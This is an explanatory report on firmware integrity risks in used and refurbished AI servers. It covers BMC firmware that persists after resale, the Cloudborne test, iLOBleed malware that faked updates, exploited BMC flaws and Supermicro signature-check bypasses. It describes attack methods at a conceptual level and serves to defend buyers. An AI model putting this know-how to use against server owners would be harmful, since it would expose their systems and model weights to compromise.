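# Used and refurbished servers as an integrity risk for buyers of AI compute

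## What a used AI server is and what can be wrong with it

A used AI server is a computer for training or running AI models that one organisation has retired and another buys second-hand. It typically has eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work, along with two ordinary processors, memory, drives and fast network cards. Companies that train large models link many such servers into a cluster. The servers work together on one training run and between them hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. A fault or an intruder in one server can therefore slow or spoil a run that hundreds of other machines share, or give an attacker access to the weights.

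Smaller clouds and AI startups buy used AI servers because they cost less than new ones and arrive sooner. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, which had until then brokered GPU rentals, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished NVIDIA H100 and A100 GPUs. The company told SiliconANGLE that requests, as opposed to completed sales, had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (*Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). In October the Minnesota reseller Core 4 Solutions offered 300 decommissioned racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

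Used AI servers are hard to value. Princeton CITP's note on the secondary market, *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), calls GPU pricing "notoriously opaque". ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) valued the GPUs, processors and memory in the eBay lot at roughly $28.1 million, less than half the asking price, not counting the racks, cooling and networking. It is clearer that prices have risen. Resource Recycling (2026) reported, from an analysis of 2.5 million processed IT assets, that resale prices for servers of all kinds reached about 2.5 times their seven-year average during 2025. On China's black market, the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Not every old GPU comes up for sale, though. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed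 contracts for its A100s into 2029, as Tom's Hardware reported in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

### From the first owner to a small cloud

When a large operator retires a server with eight H100s, no single company handles it all the way to its second owner. Describing the route therefore means combining what several companies have published about their own steps.

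The operator first decides whether to sell the machine whole or in pieces. *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity* (Gassmann and Ellis) describes how Google strips decommissioned servers for parts, which it then keeps, reuses or resells. Microsoft does much the same at six sites it calls Circular Centers, where staff remove the valuable parts and the company sells what it cannot use to third parties (Microsoft, *Circularity in Action*, 2025). Google resold 2.6 million components in 2025 and more than 54 million since 2015, according to *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026). These totals cover all kinds of data centre hardware, so they don't measure the trade in AI servers. Some large machines are also resold whole, as the racks on eBay show.

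At this stage the drives get most of the attention. Google wiped more than three million hard drives in 2024 for reuse or resale, and Microsoft shreds data-bearing devices that it cannot reuse. Most storage devices are destroyed after their first use because of security concerns, according to the Open Compute Project's *Data Sanitization for the Circular Economy*. The standard for this work is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to the target data infeasible for a given level of effort. Proper wiping protects the seller's secrets, but it gives the buyer no information about the rest of the machine.

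Erasing a server's drives does not change the firmware on its motherboard, network cards or GPUs. Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips, and it runs beneath or beside the operating system. Google's and Microsoft's accounts of how they retire hardware do not mention this firmware. Their staff may well reset it, but a later buyer cannot assume that they did.

Our server next goes to a disposal firm, known in the trade as an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company. One such firm, exIT Technologies, promises its customers an audit, followed by a report with test results and an erasure certificate for each serial number (*Sell Your Nvidia DGX Servers & AI GPUs for Top Dollar*). That report goes to the operator getting rid of the machine, and the eventual buyer sees it only if someone passes it on.

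The machine then goes to a refurbisher, a business that tests, repairs, reconfigures and resells used equipment. ServerPartDeals, a reseller, buys single cards, complete servers and GPUs still in their servers from data centres, disposal firms and other resellers. In *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), Core 4's salesperson offered to build servers to the buyer's specification and described all the used stock as thoroughly tested. The H100 machine may therefore leave the refurbisher with memory, network cards and a replacement GPU from three different sources, so its parts no longer share one history.

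The refurbisher may not update the firmware, which is a separate job. According to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, updating an eight-GPU H100 system from the preceding release takes about 85 minutes for the motherboard side, one component after another, and another 11 minutes for the GPU side. The files come from NVIDIA's Enterprise Support Portal, and a second owner may have neither a warranty nor a support account.

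The last buyer is the small cloud, and one real offer suggests what it knows when it pays. In its listing for a *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, Core 4 Solutions asks $2,599,999 for 30 eight-GPU servers with their switches and cooling. The company names the processors, memory modules, GPUs and nine network cards in each server, and includes a one-year replacement warranty. It lists no drives, so the buyer would presumably fit new ones and install a fresh operating system. The listing also doesn't give firmware versions, an earlier owner or hours of use. In the 2024 post, Core 4's salesperson did say that hard disks priced at $95 each had about 20,000 hours of use. A buyer can ask for the same figures on the GPUs, and the seller may have them.

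### Where a server keeps state without its disks

Engineers use the word "state" for whatever a device remembers between uses. With every disk out of the chassis, an AI server still remembers a great deal. NVIDIA's 2026 guide gives separate firmware versions for seven kinds of component on the GPU tray alone. On the motherboard side it adds power supplies, power-sequencing chips and the TPM, a security chip that stores keys. The parts that matter most to a buyer are these:

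| Part | What it controls | What stays in it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC (baseboard management controller) | This small computer on the motherboard can control the server even when its main processor is off. | Its own firmware, user accounts and network settings |
| UEFI | This firmware starts the main processor and loads the operating system. | The start-up code (NVIDIA lists it as SBIOS), settings and the keys that decide which operating systems may start |
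| Network cards | They carry traffic to the other servers in the cluster and to storage. | Card firmware; some cards also have processors and an operating system of their own |
| Drives | They determine what the server reads back when it asks for stored data. | Controller firmware, which survives an erasure of the data |
| GPUs | They do the arithmetic of training and hold the weights in memory while it runs. | Start-up firmware (VBIOS) |
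| GPU baseboard | It links the eight GPUs to one another and to the rest of the server. | Firmware for the switches between GPUs and for the board's own management controller |

Someone who works only from NVIDIA's 2026 guide could overlook some of the server's network cards. The only network cards it names are two Intel Ethernet cards, while NVIDIA's earlier *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* also lists firmware versions for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards that connect the server to its cluster and storage.

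The BMC deserves the most care because it gives access to the other components. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes how an administrator can rewrite the firmware of the whole GPU tray over the network with only the BMC's address, a user name, a password and the update file. NVIDIA's design includes chips that check firmware signatures, so a password alone should not let an attacker load their own code. But a forgotten BMC account still gives an outsider considerable control over the machine, and installing a fresh operating system on new drives does not remove the account.

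### Integrity, provenance and four separate problems

The standard definitions of integrity and provenance come from *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), NIST practice guide SP 1800-34. Under these definitions, a delivered device has integrity if it is genuine and nobody has changed it in an unauthorised or unexpected way. Its provenance is its full history, from creation through ownership, including any changes to the device or its parts. A record of provenance may help someone judge a server's integrity, but a server without one can still have integrity.

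For AI work, the definition of integrity must also require that the machine computes correctly. A GPU with a marginal circuit can be genuine and unaltered and still return wrong numbers, and a buyer planning a training run cares about such errors as much as about espionage. Under this definition, a used server can fall short in four ways, which differ in who causes them and who could warn the buyer.

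Deliberate tampering means that somebody altered the machine or one of its parts to target a later owner. It could be done by a criminal group, a state agency, a bribed workshop technician, or a sham supplier, which Boyens and colleagues include in their list of threats. Probably nobody else in the supply chain knows about it. The damage could be severe, since code in the BMC or UEFI runs below the tools that administrators normally use to look for intruders. From there an attacker might copy weights out of the cluster, change training code or data, or shut machines down at a chosen moment. An attacker selling on the open market cannot easily choose who buys the machine, but this protects buyers of eight-GPU servers less than buyers of office computers, because most people who want such a server are doing AI work or something close to it.

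An inherited compromise is an alteration that was aimed at someone other than the buyer and survived the sale. An intruder may have broken into the server while the first owner was using it, or a customer who rented it may have left something behind. The Cloudborne test showed how this can happen between successive customers of a rented server. The first owner might know of the break-in if its security staff found it, but the disposal firm and the refurbisher would have no particular reason to know. The intruder may have lost interest long ago, or may find that the old access now reaches the buyer's training cluster. Weights and data are then at risk, just as they are from tampering. This category also includes ordinary carelessness, such as an administrator account that the first owner never deleted.

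Parts that are not as described mainly cost the buyer money. A counterfeiter or dishonest seller may relabel a component, or an honest refurbisher may mix up two trays, and later sellers may pass the error on in good faith. The A100, for example, comes with either 40 gigabytes of memory, as in the eBay racks, or 80, as in Core 4's smaller cluster. A job that needs the larger memory will fail on the smaller card, which at least reveals the problem quickly. A part that runs slower than it should is more of a nuisance, because servers in a training run usually exchange results at every step and the slowest one delays the rest. A misdescribed part endangers the model weights only if it also has faulty circuits or firmware of unknown origin.

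A used server can have worn parts or hidden defects without anyone having acted maliciously. Years of heat and load can weaken a part, a repair or rough shipping can damage it, and some chips leave the factory with flaws that appear only under particular calculations. The first owner is most likely to know about these problems, from error logs and repair records, and may have retired the server because of them. A refurbisher knows what its own tests found. A faulty GPU can repeatedly crash a training run. It can also cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal, which may affect the model's weights before anyone notices.

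In practice a buyer sees symptoms and has to guess at the cause. Boyens and colleagues illustrate this in their guide with a case invented for teaching. A company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before and installs them in a hurry. The new servers run 25% slower than the old ones, and the security team then notices traffic to unfamiliar addresses abroad. The servers turn out to contain both counterfeit parts and malware. The company had tested the hardware before deployment and scanned its network, but neither precaution stopped the attack. The guide's percentages for likelihood and impact are not measurements.

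### What a new server shares and what resale adds

The same thing could happen with new servers. Boyens and colleagues wrote their guide mainly for new equipment, and the threats they list include attackers who compromise design, manufacture or distribution and attackers who intercept hardware on its way from a legitimate supplier. They observe that most organisations accept a delivered device without any technical check of its history. A new server can also arrive with a defective GPU or the wrong part. A comparison of used and new servers should therefore not assume that the new ones are free of these risks.

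A new server has passed through its maker, the maker's suppliers and a shipper. A used one has also spent years on a network, run by administrators and perhaps used by tenants whom the buyer will never meet, before two or three more businesses opened its case. An inherited compromise in the full sense requires an earlier user, so it is almost exclusive to used equipment, as is wear. Both new and used servers can be tampered with or falsely described, but each extra workshop adds an opportunity, and the rise in prices makes a false label more profitable.

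Resale also leaves a buyer with less information for telling these cases apart. A manufacturer can in principle vouch for what it shipped, but it did not see what a refurbisher took out and put in. Even Google's unusually detailed figures stop at the point of sale, and Daoud says the industry would benefit from seeing resold components tracked after they leave Google's custody. The guide by Boyens and colleagues covers what manufacturers and their approved partners can do, and the checks a customer can carry out electronically on what arrives. Buyers of used equipment can use those checks, but they have to find out separately what happened to the machine between leaving the manufacturer and reaching them.

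## What a test on rented servers showed about leftover firmware

In 2018 the security company Eclypsium tested whether a change to a server's firmware would survive from one user to the next. It used servers rented from IBM rather than resold ones. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and described it in *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services*, which is dated 2018 but came out on 26 February 2019.

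IBM offered the servers as "bare metal", meaning that a customer rents a whole physical machine rather than a share of one. When the customer leaves, the provider cleans the machine and rents it to someone else, so the next customer is in effect using a second-hand server. Eclypsium points out that such a server could pass through dozens of "owners", each with direct control of the hardware.

### One changed bit

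The researchers picked SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013, because it was convenient to order from. They then noticed that it used Supermicro servers, whose BMCs they already knew to be vulnerable. A program running on a server's main processor can send commands to the BMC over an internal channel that requires no password. The only remaining obstacle to loading altered firmware is a check of the update's digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the manufacturer should be able to produce, and not all BMCs performed this check.

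The test depended on getting the same machine twice, so the researchers looked for a data centre that seemed to have only a few servers of one type. They rented one, which IBM's system took about 45 minutes to prepare. They confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware on Supermicro's site, version 3.72, and recorded the chassis and product serial numbers. Next they copied the BMC's firmware and changed a single bit in a comment, which is text the computer ignores, so the change marked the firmware without affecting how it worked. The BMC accepted the altered copy as an update. According to Eclypsium, any customer could have done this without hacking skills. The researchers also created an extra BMC account with administrator rights and gave the server back.

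They used a different customer account to order more servers until IBM assigned them one with the same chassis serial number. The extra administrator account was gone, but the changed bit was still there, which meant IBM had not rewritten the BMC's firmware between customers. The BMC's logs had also survived, and its root password, which opens the most powerful account, was the same as before.

IBM had therefore only partly cleaned the BMC. Its process removed an unfamiliar account, which shows up in a list of users, but missed a change to the firmware. Checking the firmware's version number would probably not have helped, since the researchers had changed a bit in a comment in the newest version, which left the number the same. The logs and root password also remained, so the next customer could read what the previous one had been doing, and a former customer who knew the password could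 more easily take control of the machine again.

The test showed that altered firmware can persist, but the changed bit did nothing, and the test did not extend to stealing anything from a later customer. Going from a harmless change to theft may not be very difficult. Eclypsium had separately shown that an attack through the BMC could permanently disable a server. The security researcher HD Moore told Ars Technica that creating malicious firmware for Supermicro BMCs was "trivial using public tools", according to MacSurfer's copy of the article, *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server*.

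Moore had found much the same weakness at another provider in 2013, while working for the security firm Rapid7. That provider had put its BMCs behind firewalls and changed their passwords. Moore's team still loaded an older version of the firmware from inside a rented server and broke into the BMC through a known flaw. There they found plain-text passwords that the provider used on all its servers, and the BMC could reach other customers' BMCs. This provider, too, failed to detect and replace the modified firmware. Rapid7 did not publish the results at the time.

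### Low severity or 9.3 out of 10

Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018. By its account, IBM acknowledged the report four days later, referred the researchers to its contact forms in October, and did not answer when they announced in November that they planned to publish. On 25 February 2019, one day before Eclypsium's report came out, IBM (2019) published a notice confirming that an attacker could overwrite the BMC's firmware, return the server and then attack its next user.

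Barth reports in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* that IBM's security team nevertheless rated the problem as low severity. IBM argued that such attacks are difficult because a BMC has little processing power and memory, and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It also said that each client's BMCs are on a private network, separate from those of other clients.

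Eclypsium scored the same problem at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for rating security flaws. Eclypsium's inputs describe an attack that has to start on the machine itself but is easy to carry out, needs no special privileges or action by the victim, and reaches beyond the component first attacked. It also entered the highest values for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The privileges input is open to question, because a customer who rewrites the firmware normally has administrator rights on the rented server. If those rights count as a privilege that the attack requires, the score falls to 8.2, which is "high" instead of "critical" but still far above the "low" band's upper limit of 3.9.

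The two companies were partly answering different questions. This kind of CVSS score measures how bad an attack would be. It doesn't account for how often such attacks happen or how one company has arranged its networks, which were the main grounds for IBM's case. The separate networks should keep an altered BMC from attacking other customers' BMCs, which Moore had found within reach at the other provider, but they do much less to protect the customer whose own server contains the altered BMC.

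IBM's argument about processing power is weaker. Eclypsium replied that a BMC has continual access to the server's files, memory, keyboard and screen, and can send data to an outside network. Stealing a password this way takes hardly any computing. A slow controller would need much longer to copy a model's weights because they are so large, so the limit may matter more for an AI company than it did for IBM's ordinary customers. IBM's statement that it found no exploitation is also hard to assess, because the notice does not describe how IBM searched for it.

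Both companies had an interest in the outcome. IBM was defending a service it sold, and Eclypsium sells firmware security products, as The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* pointed out. Eclypsium has the better argument about the harm an attack could do, but neither company measured how likely an attack was.

IBM responded by announcing that before a server went to another customer, it would overwrite the BMC's firmware with the factory version, erase the logs and generate new passwords. It applied this even to BMCs that reported up-to-date firmware, which is sensible because Eclypsium's altered copy was based on the latest version. The notice covers only the BMC. Eclypsium had warned that an attacker might also hide code in the UEFI, drives or network cards, though it did not test this.

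Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorised access to the hardware on the morning of 26 February. This does not necessarily mean the remedy had failed. IBM had promised to reflash servers before passing them on, so a server still in use would not yet have been reflashed. Moore made the more basic objection that malicious firmware can interfere with the software tool meant to replace it.

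### How far the result applies to resale

Eclypsium reported on one machine at one provider and chose hardware it knew to be vulnerable, so its result cannot be used to estimate how many used servers contain altered firmware. Eclypsium wrote that the weakness was common to many cloud providers, but it described a test at only one. Moore's account adds a second provider, from several years earlier. John Loucaides, a vice president at Eclypsium, argued that smaller companies were likely to have the same problem because they lacked IBM's resources (quoted in ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM*). His argument is plausible and would also apply to small resellers, but it is not a test result.

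The age and make of the server also matter. Manufacturers other than Supermicro also sold servers that accepted unsigned firmware. Eclypsium's *Vulnerable Firmware in the Supply Chain of Enterprise Servers* (2019) describes BMC firmware from the supplier Vertiv, used in some Lenovo and Gigabyte servers, that verified only a checksum before installing an update. A checksum is a number calculated from the file's contents. It catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one.

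Newer servers are better protected. Lenovo used signed updates in later models, and Eclypsium confirmed this on one of them. Supermicro states that its systems from the 12th generation onward check the signature when they install firmware. For the earlier X11 and H11 systems, it describes signatures that let customers verify their downloads. A board that enforces the check during installation should reject Eclypsium's one-bit change. But the check can have flaws. Goodin (2025), in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, reported two vulnerabilities that could let attackers install malicious firmware on Supermicro boards, one of them the result of an incomplete patch. A buyer should therefore ask which generation of motherboard a used server has, but even a recent one may be vulnerable.

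Leftover firmware is in some ways a bigger problem when servers are sold than when they are rented. IBM owned its servers throughout, so it could correct the cleaning process for its whole fleet once Eclypsium exposed the gap. When a server is resold, each business that handles it may assume that another has reset the firmware. Workshop staff can also open the case and write to a firmware chip with a programming device, which avoids the signature check that a remote customer has to get past. Some servers check their firmware again at start-up and may catch such a change.

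A buyer such as a small cloud can add to the risk by connecting all its BMCs to one management network. That setup lacks the separation that IBM described, so an attacker could use one altered BMC to try to compromise the rest of the cluster. The attacker would also have longer to do so, since a buyer typically keeps a server for years.

Other features of a sale work in the buyer's favour. An attacker can rent a server for very little money, and the provider soon passes it to another customer. But to reach the buyer of a used AI server, an attacker must have rented, broken into or handled that machine before the sale. The server also starts up again on a different network, so an old root password is useless to someone who cannot reach the BMC, and malicious firmware that tries to contact its author has to get through the new owner's firewall.

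Unlike a tenant, an owner can also open the server and physically disable the BMC with a jumper, a small connector on the motherboard. Moore doubted that IBM could solve the problem any other way. The owner can also replace a suspect chip or keep the machine off the network until someone has examined it.

### Erasing data and restoring firmware

NIST revised its sanitization guidelines, SP 800-88, in 2025 for the first time since 2014. In announcing the revision, NIST said the focus had moved from hands-on decisions about wiping to an organisation-wide programme for keeping sensitive information confidential. For most technical details, the revision refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, which covers sanitizing storage devices.

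The public draft from July 2025 sets out the procedure. An organisation first decides how sensitive its information is, whether it wants to reuse the storage device and whether the device will leave its control. It then chooses one of three methods:

- **Clear** overwrites or resets the storage that a user can normally reach. It protects against simple attempts to recover the data.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
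- **Destroy** also makes recovery infeasible, but the device can no longer store data.

Afterwards, somebody checks that the operation finished without errors and decides whether any remaining risk to confidentiality is acceptable. The organisation should then complete a certificate that lists the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name of the person who checked the result.

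In the draft, NIST does not ask anyone to check that firmware is genuine or to restore it to the manufacturer's version, and the list of certificate details includes no firmware version. NIST's summary of the main changes in the final revision lists no such additions. The omission follows from the draft's scope, since NIST writes there that the security concern "revolves around the recorded data rather than the media itself".

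The guidelines partly cover firmware chips, because the draft counts flash memory and networking devices as storage media and notes that a desktop computer has storage on its motherboard as well as in its hard drive. On that reading, IBM should have dealt with the logs and the root password that Eclypsium found if it considered them sensitive. But the altered firmware contained no secret belonging to the earlier customer, so an organisation could follow the guidelines carefully and still leave it in place.

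Even a properly sanitized drive may keep more than a buyer expects. Many drives encrypt the data written to them, and their owner can sanitize them in a fraction of a second by erasing the encryption key. The draft notes that the encryption may not cover areas set aside for programs that run before the operating system starts. In its sample description of such a drive, the encryption excludes one of these areas and the device logs, and the logs remain after the key is erased. NIST calls it a common misconception that a sanitized drive will be in the same state as a factory-new one.

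Restoring firmware takes different work from erasing data. Erasure succeeds if nobody can recover the old contents, and it matters little what replaces them. A firmware chip must end up with exactly the right contents, since a server with a blank BMC chip has no working BMC. Restoring the chip requires an authentic copy of the firmware from the manufacturer, a way to write it that the old firmware cannot block, and a way to compare the result with the original. An erasure certificate covers none of this, so a buyer would need a separate record of which components the refurbisher reflashed, which versions it installed, and how it checked them.

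The manufacturer's Statement of Volatility, described in the draft, could help in drawing up that record. It identifies the parts of a product that can retain sensitive data, so a buyer could use it to find storage that a drive wipe does not reach. NIST advises caution when comparing these statements because manufacturers do not all describe the details the same way.

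## Whether updating the firmware cleans a used server

A careful buyer will usually install the manufacturer's latest firmware before putting a used server to work. The update closes known security holes, but it may not remove malware already in the BMC's firmware. A BMC normally installs its own updates, so that malware can keep the new version out. If the BMC does write the new firmware to its chip, the update replaces the old firmware, including any alterations. IBM relied on this when it promised to reflash its rented servers after the Cloudborne test.

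### Malware that faked an update

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, described malware it had found in Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the baseboard management controller (BMC) in HPE servers, and called it iLOBleed. The company had investigated several such cases since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The attackers had hidden a module in the iLO firmware, where it survived a reinstallation of the operating system. They used it to erase the server's disks, and set it to erase them again at intervals in case somebody restored the machine.

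An administrator who tried to remove iLOBleed with a firmware update would have seen the update appear to succeed. The malware blocked the new firmware but produced the usual messages and log entries and displayed the new version number, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*. But the attackers overlooked that HPE had since redesigned iLO's web pages, and the malware still displayed the old design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a login page in the style of version 2.30 that gives its version as 2.55. Amnpardaz advised administrators to look for this mismatch but thought attackers might correct it.

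Amnpardaz did not establish how the attackers got in. They could have used iLO's own network port, or worked from the server's operating system with administrator rights. Unplugging iLO's network cable would not have stopped the second method. The company thought the malware was expensive enough to be the work of a well-funded group, and was puzzled that such a group would use it to destroy data, which tends to prompt an investigation. Someone who used the same method to copy a model's weights would not draw attention in this way, so the cases that investigators find may be the ones that cause obvious damage.

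HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about who was at risk. HPE (2022) said that the malware exploited an iLO 4 flaw HPE had disclosed and patched in 2017, and that iLO 2, 3 and 5 did not have the flaw. It told customers to install the 2017 update. An Amnpardaz researcher replied on HPE's support forum, in the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), that customers who had installed it could still be in danger. The researcher wrote that Amnpardaz had found the malware itself only in iLO 4, but had seen the attacks affect fully patched servers from several generations, including the newer G10 with iLO 5. Malware already in the controller would fake the update. An attacker could also infect an updated controller by reinstalling an older, vulnerable version of the firmware, and then upgrade it again.

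HPE's patch protects a clean controller against the 2017 flaw for as long as the patch stays installed, but it does little for a controller that already contains iLOBleed. The researcher's claim about patched servers is harder to assess, because the reply gave no details of the cases and an infected controller can display a patched version number. Goodin reported that the owners of the compromised machines had not installed the patch. That could still fit the researcher's account, because a patched machine becomes unpatched if an attacker downgrades its firmware.

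Downgrading the firmware was easy at the time. According to Hulshof in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from a Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, HPE shipped G10 servers with the setting that prevents downgrades turned off, and earlier servers had no such setting. Someone who buys a used G10 server should therefore check this setting as well as the firmware version.

The infected servers that Amnpardaz examined show that BMC malware can survive fresh drives, a new operating system and a firmware update, which are most of the steps a buyer would think to take. Those servers were in use at the time, so the case doesn't show how often malware passes through a resale. HPE used iLO 4 in ordinary servers that are older than any H100 machine, but such servers are still in circulation. Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO controllers exposed on the public internet, and about two thirds of them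 were iLO 4. A small cloud might well buy a few of these servers for storage or for scheduling jobs on its GPU servers.

### A BMC flaw on the US government's list

In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker bypass the login over a network and gain full administrator rights. It is in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the company AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and its *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue.

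CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, so the entry shows that somebody used this one in a real attack. The agency receives threat reports from outside parties and validates them, according to Eclypsium's *CVE-2024-54085*, but the public cannot examine the evidence. CISA named no victims, attackers or methods. Eclypsium suspected espionage groups working for the Chinese government, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. The groups it named have a history of exploiting firmware, which makes them plausible suspects but does not connect them to these attacks.

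For a buyer of used servers, the most important unknown is what the attackers did once they had access. They could have rewritten the BMC or UEFI firmware, as Eclypsium points out, and such a change could remain after the server is sold. They could also have installed ransomware or switched the server off, neither of which would affect a second owner.

CVE-2024-54085 matters for AI hardware because NVIDIA, Supermicro, Gigabyte and ASRock all use MegaRAC in some products, and not every maker had released a patch when the listing appeared. NVIDIA's own security team had already examined a BMC firmware package that is common in data centres, where it found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. This work also let NVIDIA check whether its own products were susceptible. None of this means that anyone has attacked an AI server through the flaw.

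The catalogue probably understates how often attackers target BMCs. It listed no BMC flaw until 2025, although iLOBleed was in use by 2020 and attackers were exploiting the 2017 iLO flaw well before then. Exposure is easier to measure than attacks. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports a survey of 130,448 management devices on corporate networks, nearly all of them BMCs. An intruder without a password could easily exploit 8.3% of them through flaws that were already public, and 29.2% when the project's newly found flaws are included. Most vulnerable controllers have presumably never been broken into, but a buyer who knows nothing about a server's first network cannot assume that intruders were unable to reach its BMC there.

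CISA's listing required federal agencies to patch by a deadline. A patch blocks later attackers but does not undo changes an earlier attacker has already made to the firmware. More recently, CISA has allowed for this in a 2026 entry for a flaw in a Cisco product, which refers agencies to its requirements for forensic triage (a search for signs of an earlier break-in) as well as its guidance on updates.

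### Three attempts to repair one check

Supermicro needed more than a year to repair the signature check that should keep altered firmware out of its BMCs. NVIDIA's security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in newer boards. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Binarly bypassed those fixes too. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (Binarly, 2026) dates the company's report of one of these later bypasses to 16 October 2025. The final patches came out in January 2026, after three full release cycles by Ivanov's count in *Have you patched?* (2026).

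The flaws arose because the check used information inside the update file to determine which parts of the file the signature covered, and an attacker could change that information. A file with altered contents could then pass as genuine. Binarly demonstrated this on real hardware, where the altered firmware was installed and ran when the BMC started.

An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to do this, which is one reason Supermicro rated the flaws 7.2 out of 10 and not higher. That requirement protects a server in a locked data centre fairly well, but much less during a resale, because the first owner's staff had this access and a refurbisher may need it.

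Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 lists more than a hundred affected board models, from the X11 generation to the X14. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. CISA rated exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total" in Supermicro's entry in the public vulnerability database. Binarly's chief told Goodin that the flaws found in 2025 also affected Supermicro servers in AI data centres. That makes them more relevant to used GPU servers than iLOBleed was, though the evidence of actual attacks is weaker.

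Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 patches and concluded that they work. They also prevent a return to the older versions that he tried. He had two reservations:

- Supermicro did not replace the key with which it signs firmware. The old, vulnerable versions therefore still carry valid signatures, and only the new checks keep them out.
- On one of the newer boards, Supermicro put the repair in the BMC's ordinary software, although the original check ran in a protected environment. An attacker who already had full control of the BMC could potentially bypass it.

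For a used server, the more serious problem is that the firmware already on the BMC has to install the patch. The patch makes it harder to put altered firmware on a clean board, but the buyer needs to know whether somebody did so before the patch existed. An X12 board that went into service in 2022 had the vulnerable check for about four years. If somebody altered the firmware during that time, the buyer is relying on the altered firmware to install the patch.

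Patching an old board can also take more than one step. Supermicro warns that some boards need a transitional firmware version first, so if a buyer skips the release notes, the update may fail even though no one has tampered with the board.

Such flaws continued to appear after January 2026. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 credits CoreWeave's security testers with finding another BMC flaw, which could lead to "permanent compromise of the controller". In August, Moore presented 123 confirmed findings in management devices from 31 vendors. The affected products include Supermicro's BMCs, HPE's iLO and OpenBMC, an open-source system that NVIDIA and others use, according to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* and Moore's slides. Moore adds that combining several flaws often gives an attacker administrator rights, but that getting from there into the firmware is "tough".

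### Why a success message proves so little

Ivanov describes how an ordinary update works on a Supermicro server. An administrator uploads a file, and the BMC reads a public key from its own flash chip, where the key is part of the firmware already running. The BMC then calculates a digest of the new firmware, a short number that depends on every byte, and uses the key to check that the manufacturer signed that digest. If the check succeeds, the BMC writes the new firmware to the chip. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (Black Hat, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in HPE's iLO 5, where a program inside the controller both checks the signature and writes the flash memory.

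A signature check of this kind is designed to protect a healthy BMC from a bad file, so it doesn't help if the BMC is already compromised. An attacker who controls the running firmware controls the key, the signature calculation, the writing of the new firmware and the final status message. They can discard the genuine update and still display its version number, as iLOBleed did. This is possible because, in Moore's words, "the controller reports its own version".

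Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 used servers contains malware like iLOBleed, and that updates appear to succeed on 98% of servers, whether clean or infected. Among 10,000 servers, the buyer would see success on 9,702 clean machines and 98 infected ones. The infected share of these is still 1%, so a success message doesn't change the probability that a server has this kind of malware. The old login page was evidence of infection because infected controllers displayed it and properly updated ones did not.

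Updating the firmware is still worthwhile. Many alterations will be cruder than iLOBleed and have no code to block an update, so a successful update will replace the altered firmware. Updating also protects the new owner from people who exploit published flaws, but it cannot rule out tampering by an attacker who planned for an update.

A buyer might try to check the firmware by copying it from the controller and comparing it with a genuine version. The Amnpardaz researcher wrote in January 2022 that there was no way to verify an HPE server's firmware. Amnpardaz soon published a free scanner that compares a copy of the iLO firmware with a list of known good versions, according to Padvish's *What is iLO?*. Such a tool is less reliable if it gets its copy from the running controller, because sufficiently well-written malware could substitute a clean one.

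An update may also leave the BMC's saved settings unchanged. Moore found a way to hide code in those settings without changing the firmware. The method worked on roughly four generations of equipment, and resetting the BMC did not remove the code. The firmware would still match the manufacturer's copy, and an update that preserved the settings would presumably preserve the code too.

A controller can run the latest firmware and still have its factory password. Moore identified 694 iLO controllers in service with their factory passwords, and 269 of them ran the last firmware that HPE issued for iLO 4. HPE prints this password on a label attached to the server, and Moore found some of these passwords in photographs in resale listings. A buyer who resets an HPE controller should therefore set a new password immediately.

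### Writing the chips from outside

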